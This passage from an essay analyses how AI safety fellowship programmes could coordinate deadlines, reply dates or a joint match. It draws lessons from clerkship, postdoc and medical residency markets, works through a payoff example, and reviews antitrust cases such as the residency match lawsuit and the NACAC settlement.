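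Proof of an early offer is less useful if the applicant is afraid to use it. A student can forward an offer letter to another university and leave the two deans to resolve the matter, and a physicist can send a report to the Rumor Mill. In clerkship hiring, the main witness to a judge's early offer is a student who has just accepted a job with that judge. The student also has no equivalent of a dean to complain to, because federal judges have life tenure and the hiring plan is voluntary.

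Repeated dealings can't by themselves explain the difference, because judges also hire every year and know one another. But research groups both hire researchers and send their own students into the market, while judges mostly just hire. A professor who hires a postdoc in January often has a student looking for a post elsewhere, and wants other groups to give that student time. This dual role would also help explain why physicists went to such trouble to repair their agreement.

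Applicants' freedom to renege on an acceptance is probably important, but its effect can't be isolated from these cases. Doctoral students can renege and law clerks in practice cannot, but the two markets differ in nearly everything else. The better evidence comes from the laboratory experiment, where hiring moved later once applicants could renege. However, the particle theorists' market has kept a common date for most of two decades, although the terms of their accord include no right to resign.

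A common date also has to leave enough time for the offers that follow it. Particle theorists needed two or three weeks to settle nearly all their hiring, and their jobs start months later. The clinical psychologists had a few hours, and directors spent them looking for candidates who would accept immediately. Judges hire more than a year before a clerk starts, so they could give candidates longer to decide. They don't, presumably because a judge who waits a week for one answer may find that the other good candidates have accepted other offers.

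An agreement doesn't have to include every employer to be useful, but it seems to need each employer's closest rivals. The particle theorists exempted fellowships such as the European Union's Marie Curie awards, whose timing their groups can't control. The mathematicians persuaded the funder that mattered most to them to announce its results before their common date. Many other judges ignore the liberal judges' plan, but it survives, perhaps because liberal judges compete mainly with one another for clerks.

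## What fellowship programmes would need to coordinate

AI safety fellowships could probably coordinate without every programme, but those competing for the same people at the same time of year would have to take part. No dean or professional society has authority over these programmes, so each would need its own reason to join. The table lists the options from least to most demanding.

| Step | Who must join | Who gains by staying out | What breaks it |
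|---|---|---|---|
| Publish timetables early | Any single programme | A programme that wants to surprise its rivals | Dates that slip |
| Space out application deadlines | Programmes with many applicants in common | Famous programmes, which applicants put first anyway | Too many cohorts for the calendar |
| Hold offers open until a shared date | Close rivals with similar start dates | Lesser-known programmes that win people with short deadlines | Fast-starting cohorts, visas, a rival that ignores the date |
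| Run a joint match among similar programmes | The same rivals and their mentors | A programme that recruits before the match | Private deals, mentors with places in two programmes |
| Run one match for all programmes | Nearly everyone | Programmes that start quickly or at unusual times | Different lengths and start dates |

### Timetables and application deadlines

A programme can publish its timetable without anyone else's agreement. Applicants need to know when each round falls, how much work it involves, when offers go out and when answers are due. An early list of mentors also helps, because someone who spends 20 minutes reading about each of ten mentors needs more than three hours before starting to write. The main reason to keep the timetable vague is that a programme hoping to make offers just before a rival does won't want the rival to know the date.

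When two deadlines clash, the lesser-known programme usually loses more applicants, because busy people skip its application first. It has good reason to move its deadline even if the famous programme won't. But the year is too short to keep every deadline apart. Ten programmes with two cohorts a year and two rounds per cohort would have 40 deadlines, and giving applicants two free weekends for each would take 80 weekends. Programmes could ask applicants where else they are applying, then separate only the deadlines that clash for many people.

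Small changes to start dates could help people who want to do two fellowships in a row. MATS's autumn 2026 cohort ended on 4 December, three days after Iliad's December cohort began. Iliad's November cohort runs until 5 February, 17 days after MATS's winter cohort starts.

### A shared reply date

Fellowship programmes start in every season, so a single annual reply date, like the 15 April date that graduate schools use, would not suit them. Four dates a year might work better.

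Suppose the reply dates were 15 February, 15 May, 15 August and 15 November. MATS closed applications on 7 June for its autumn 2026 cohort and on 6 September for winter 2027. That would have left it about ten weeks before the next reply date each time. After the reply date, fellows would have had six weeks before the autumn cohort started and nine before the winter one.

Six weeks is a short time in which to leave a job and a home. The former fellow who complained about clashing deadlines heard from MATS in mid-November, gave notice at work the next Monday and had six weeks to move out of a flat in South Africa. Someone who also needed a visa could run out of time. Programmes could make early offers to people who need longer to move, and those who were sure could accept at once.

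Iliad could hardly use this calendar, because holding offers open until 15 November would have left fellows in its cohort starting on 1 December only 16 days to get to London or the San Francisco area.

A right to withdraw would suit mixed start dates better. Programmes could agree, for instance, that anyone may give up an accepted place until halfway between the offer and the start. If the offer was made ten weeks ahead, the programme would have at least five weeks to find a replacement, who might need a visa or have to give notice. A programme with a long waiting list could manage this more easily than one with a single suitable reserve.

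Applicants would need to know about the rule to use it. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Sign Onto the April 15 Resolution* asks universities to include the resolution, or a link to it, with every offer it covers. Fellowships could do the same. The Council also reviews the resolution every five years and asks its members whether 15 April is still the best date. Fellowships would need to review their dates more often, since MATS added a season in 2026 and Iliad announced three extra cohorts at once.

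### Obstacles to a joint match

A joint match would work best for programmes with similar lengths, locations and start dates. Even then, some mentors could take fellows through more than one programme. For example, MATS has mentors from Anthropic, which also runs its own fellowship.

Suppose a mentor has time for one fellow but offers a place in each of two programmes. If the programmes choose separately, the mentor could end up with two fellows. A joint match could limit the mentor to one, but it would also have to respect the limit that each programme's budget puts on its total number of fellows. The stability proof by Abraham and colleagues does not cover limits that overlap in this way. The mentor could avoid the problem by choosing one programme in advance, but might miss a better fellow in the other.

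Company fellowships are harder to coordinate because a company can use one to try out future employees. If its preferred candidate goes elsewhere, such a company may lose a future employee as well as a few months of research. It can also bypass the match by offering that candidate a job, much as Toronto's law firms chose students for summer work before the articling match.

A match for all programmes would also have to handle applicants who want two places in a row. An applicant might most want nine weeks at Pivotal followed by five months at Astra, but prefer MATS to either of those alone. Applicants can't express this by ranking programmes one at a time. The match could let them rank combinations, but a stable matching might then not exist, as can happen when couples apply together for medical residencies.

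### Would a prestigious programme join?

Suppose a famous programme, North, has 40 places and makes its offers in November. A lesser-known programme, South, makes offers in September and gives people a week to reply. All of North's 40 favourite applicants prefer North to South, but six accept South's offer because they can't be sure of getting into North. North fills those six places from its waiting list. If a favourite is worth 10 to North and a reserve is worth 8, its cohort is worth

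34 × 10 + 6 × 8 = 388.

Now suppose the two programmes consider a joint match in December. If both join, North can get the six favourites it used to lose. But two favourites can't get visas in time because of the later date, and helping to run the match takes the equivalent of 3 points off North's total, which is 38 × 10 + 2 × 8 − 3 = 393.

If North commits to December but South does not, South has longer to recruit and takes ten of North's favourites. North's total falls to 373. The last column shows how the results change if reserves are nearly as good as favourites.

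| | Reserves worth 8 | Reserves worth 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps its November date | 388 | 397 |
| Both join the match | 393 | 396 |
| North waits until December, South stays out | 373 | 391 |

North should join a match only if South does too, and only if North's reserve candidates are clearly worse than its favourites. Mentors' rankings are noisy, so the second condition may often not hold. A programme that turns away many people it would gladly take has little to gain from a match.

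North could protect itself by signing on the condition that South signs too, as the particle theorists did with their accord. But South also needs a reason to join. If the six people it wins from North are worth 9 points each to South, and their replacements would be worth 7, South would lose 12 points by giving them up. It would recover some of that loss from applicants who now refuse its September offer, wait for North and end up with neither. If the match brought South four of these applicants, also worth 9 each, in place of fellows worth 7, its net loss would be 4. North could make up the rest by referring two strong people from its waiting list who would not otherwise have applied to South.

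North could also keep its November date and make offers to the six favourites who have already accepted places at South. If all six moved, North's cohort would be worth 400, more than it could get from the match, and South would have six places to refill. Applicants may be reluctant to break a promise in such a small field, but a recognised right to withdraw would make leaving easier. Gastroenterologists brought back their match with a rule of this kind, and about four in five eligible programmes joined. If South expected to lose people in November, it would have less reason to recruit in September and more reason to agree to a common date.

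### The case for leaving programmes separate

It takes time to assemble a thick market, one with many applicants and mentors available at once. Iliad opened its extra cohorts because it believes there may be little time to prepare for advanced AI, so researchers should start as soon as possible. If people become ready to start at random times, they wait on average about two weeks for a monthly cohort and six and a half weeks for a quarterly one. For 100 fellows, quarterly cohorts would add about eight years of waiting in total.

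The gain from better matching may be smaller than the loss from delaying start dates. In Niederle and Roth's laboratory markets, replacing exploding offers with open ones raised the total payoff from 93% to 96% of the maximum. A 3% improvement in a 12-week fellowship is worth about two days' work. Most people do something useful while they wait, so a month's delay loses much less than a month's work, but it could easily lose more than two days'. The comparison is rough, because fit may matter more in research than it did in the experiment. Even so, it suggests that programmes should not delay their start dates much to coordinate.

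Separate programmes also give applicants several chances a year. Someone who is ill in September can apply again in October, and someone whose application was weak can improve it. With a single annual match, either could have to wait a year for another chance. The House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a staff report highly critical of the American residency match, makes a similar complaint about doctors who fail to match. It counts at least 9,426 people who registered in 2025 and still had no post after the supplementary round. Some of them may never have submitted a ranked list, and a shortage of posts would have left many without one under any system. But those who want to try again usually have to wait until the next year.

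Each mentor in a match would still submit a separate ranking, so the match alone would not make every programme repeat the same mistake. That would be a risk only if programmes also used a shared test or score to decide which applicants any mentor saw.

Variety also lets programmes learn from each other. If MATS, Anthropic and LASR Labs all matched people the same way, it would be harder to find out which method works best.

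### The lawsuit against the residency match

Programmes that compete for the same people also have to consider competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the government has applied it to non-profit organisations. Programmes in London and Cambridge would have to consider British law as well.

The best-known American challenge to a match began in May 2002. According to Wayne State University's *Supreme Court issues final ruling to end residents lawsuit* (2007), three former residents sued the NRMP, its five sponsors, the body that accredits residencies and 29 teaching hospitals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's August 2004 opinion, *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges* (2004), sets out their claim that three practices together held down pay: the match replaced individual negotiation,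 accreditation rules limited the number of posts and made it hard to change hospitals, and hospitals shared pay information through surveys. In February 2004 the court let the central claim go ahead.

Two months later, Congress passed a law to protect medical matches. Under this law, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, running or joining such a match does not violate antitrust law, and federal courts may not admit evidence of these activities to support any other antitrust claim. The law does not protect an agreement between programmes to fix stipends.

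The court dismissed the residents' claims because the ban kept them from using evidence about the match, which was central to the conspiracy they alleged. It did so even though the residents had not argued that the match itself was illegal, and the court accepted that lawful acts can form part of an unlawful conspiracy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007, so no court ever decided whether the match had illegally held down pay.

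Other fields can therefore take little reassurance from the case. The 2004 law covers only residencies and fellowships for doctors, so it would not protect a match for AI safety fellowships.

Even the doctors' antitrust exemption is now in dispute. A House subcommittee opened an investigation in March 2025 and held a hearing that May. According to AAMC's *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*, some witnesses blamed the match for low pay and limited mobility, while others warned that ending it could create disorder. In December the NRMP (2025) replied that the inquiry rested on "significant misunderstandings" and noted that it had not testified at the hearing.

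In a March 2026 report, House Judiciary Committee staff urged Congress to consider repealing the law. As evidence that hospitals fix pay, they noted that over 95% of hospitals give all their new residents the same starting salary. But this may show only that hospitals use standard pay scales, and the research on medical matches makes it unlikely that the match accounts for most of the low pay.

The report also criticises the rules that keep programmes and applicants in the match. Under the NRMP's "All In" policy, a residency programme that joins must try to fill all its positions through a national match. An applicant who rejects the result can be banned for one to three years, or permanently. These rules discourage private deals that could destroy the match, but they also limit people's ability to negotiate elsewhere. A fellowship match might need similar rules, and no special law would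 protect them.

The *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in April 2026, would repeal the 2004 law. Senator Lee's office says in *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* that the bill would not eliminate or restructure the match. It would let people challenge the match in court, where the NRMP could still defend it.

Application systems can also attract lawsuits. *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* (Roth, 2026) describes one in which a software company accuses a competitor of anticompetitive conduct, and another in which a doctor accuses the AAMC of using a monopoly over residency applications to overcharge applicants. A free application form shared by several fellowships would avoid the complaint about fees, but a company selling a rival system might still object if all the programmes had to use the form.

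### The settlement over college admissions

Another case concerns common dates more directly. The National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC) set mandatory rules for how its member colleges could recruit undergraduates. In the Department of Justice's *United States v. National Association for College Admission Counseling* (2020), the government challenged three of them:

- Colleges could not invite past applicants who had enrolled elsewhere to transfer, except in limited circumstances.
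- They could not offer special incentives to people who applied through early decision, which commits a student to attend if admitted.
- They could not try to recruit students who had committed to another college, and after 1 May they faced limits on improving their offers even to students who had not replied.

The government called the 1 May cut-off arbitrary. NACAC let colleges admit people from waiting lists as late as 1 August, even if they had committed elsewhere, so the government saw no good reason to stop other colleges from making better offers. But it said that many of NACAC's other rules, which included the dates when applications open and close, "appear to strengthen the market".

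The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2019) argues that a restriction on competition is unlawful unless it is reasonably necessary to a separate, legitimate collaboration. NACAC could run college fairs and set application dates without stopping colleges from competing for students.

NACAC's members voted to drop the three rules in September 2019, and the government sued and settled that December. NACAC's *US Department of Justice Settlement* confirms that a court later entered the judgment. The judgment bars NACAC from restoring the rules, or adopting similar ones, for up to seven years. NACAC did not admit breaking the law, and the government did not have to prove its case at trial.

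The two cases suggest which agreements among fellowships would carry more risk, although neither settles how a court would treat them.

| Agreement | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|
| Each programme publishes its own timetable | Little risk, since the programmes need not agree on anything |
| Programmes coordinate application dates | Lower risk, since the government did not object to NACAC's application dates |
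| Applicants need not reply before a shared date | Probably lower risk if programmes can still improve their offers and applicants can still change their minds |
| Programmes run a voluntary match and set their own stipends | Uncertain, because the 2004 law would not apply |
| A match requires members to fill every place through it | More risk, because it restricts deals outside the match |
| Programmes promise not to recruit each other's fellows | High risk, because it resembles the rules NACAC dropped |
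| Programmes agree on stipends | High risk, since Congress left such agreements unprotected even in medicine |

A reply date is riskier when it comes with a rule that makes it harder for universities to compete for students who have already committed. NACAC's 1 May rule did this, as did the written release that the Council of Graduate Schools used to require after 15 April. The council dropped that requirement soon after the NACAC settlement, though the timing alone doesn't show that the settlement was the reason.
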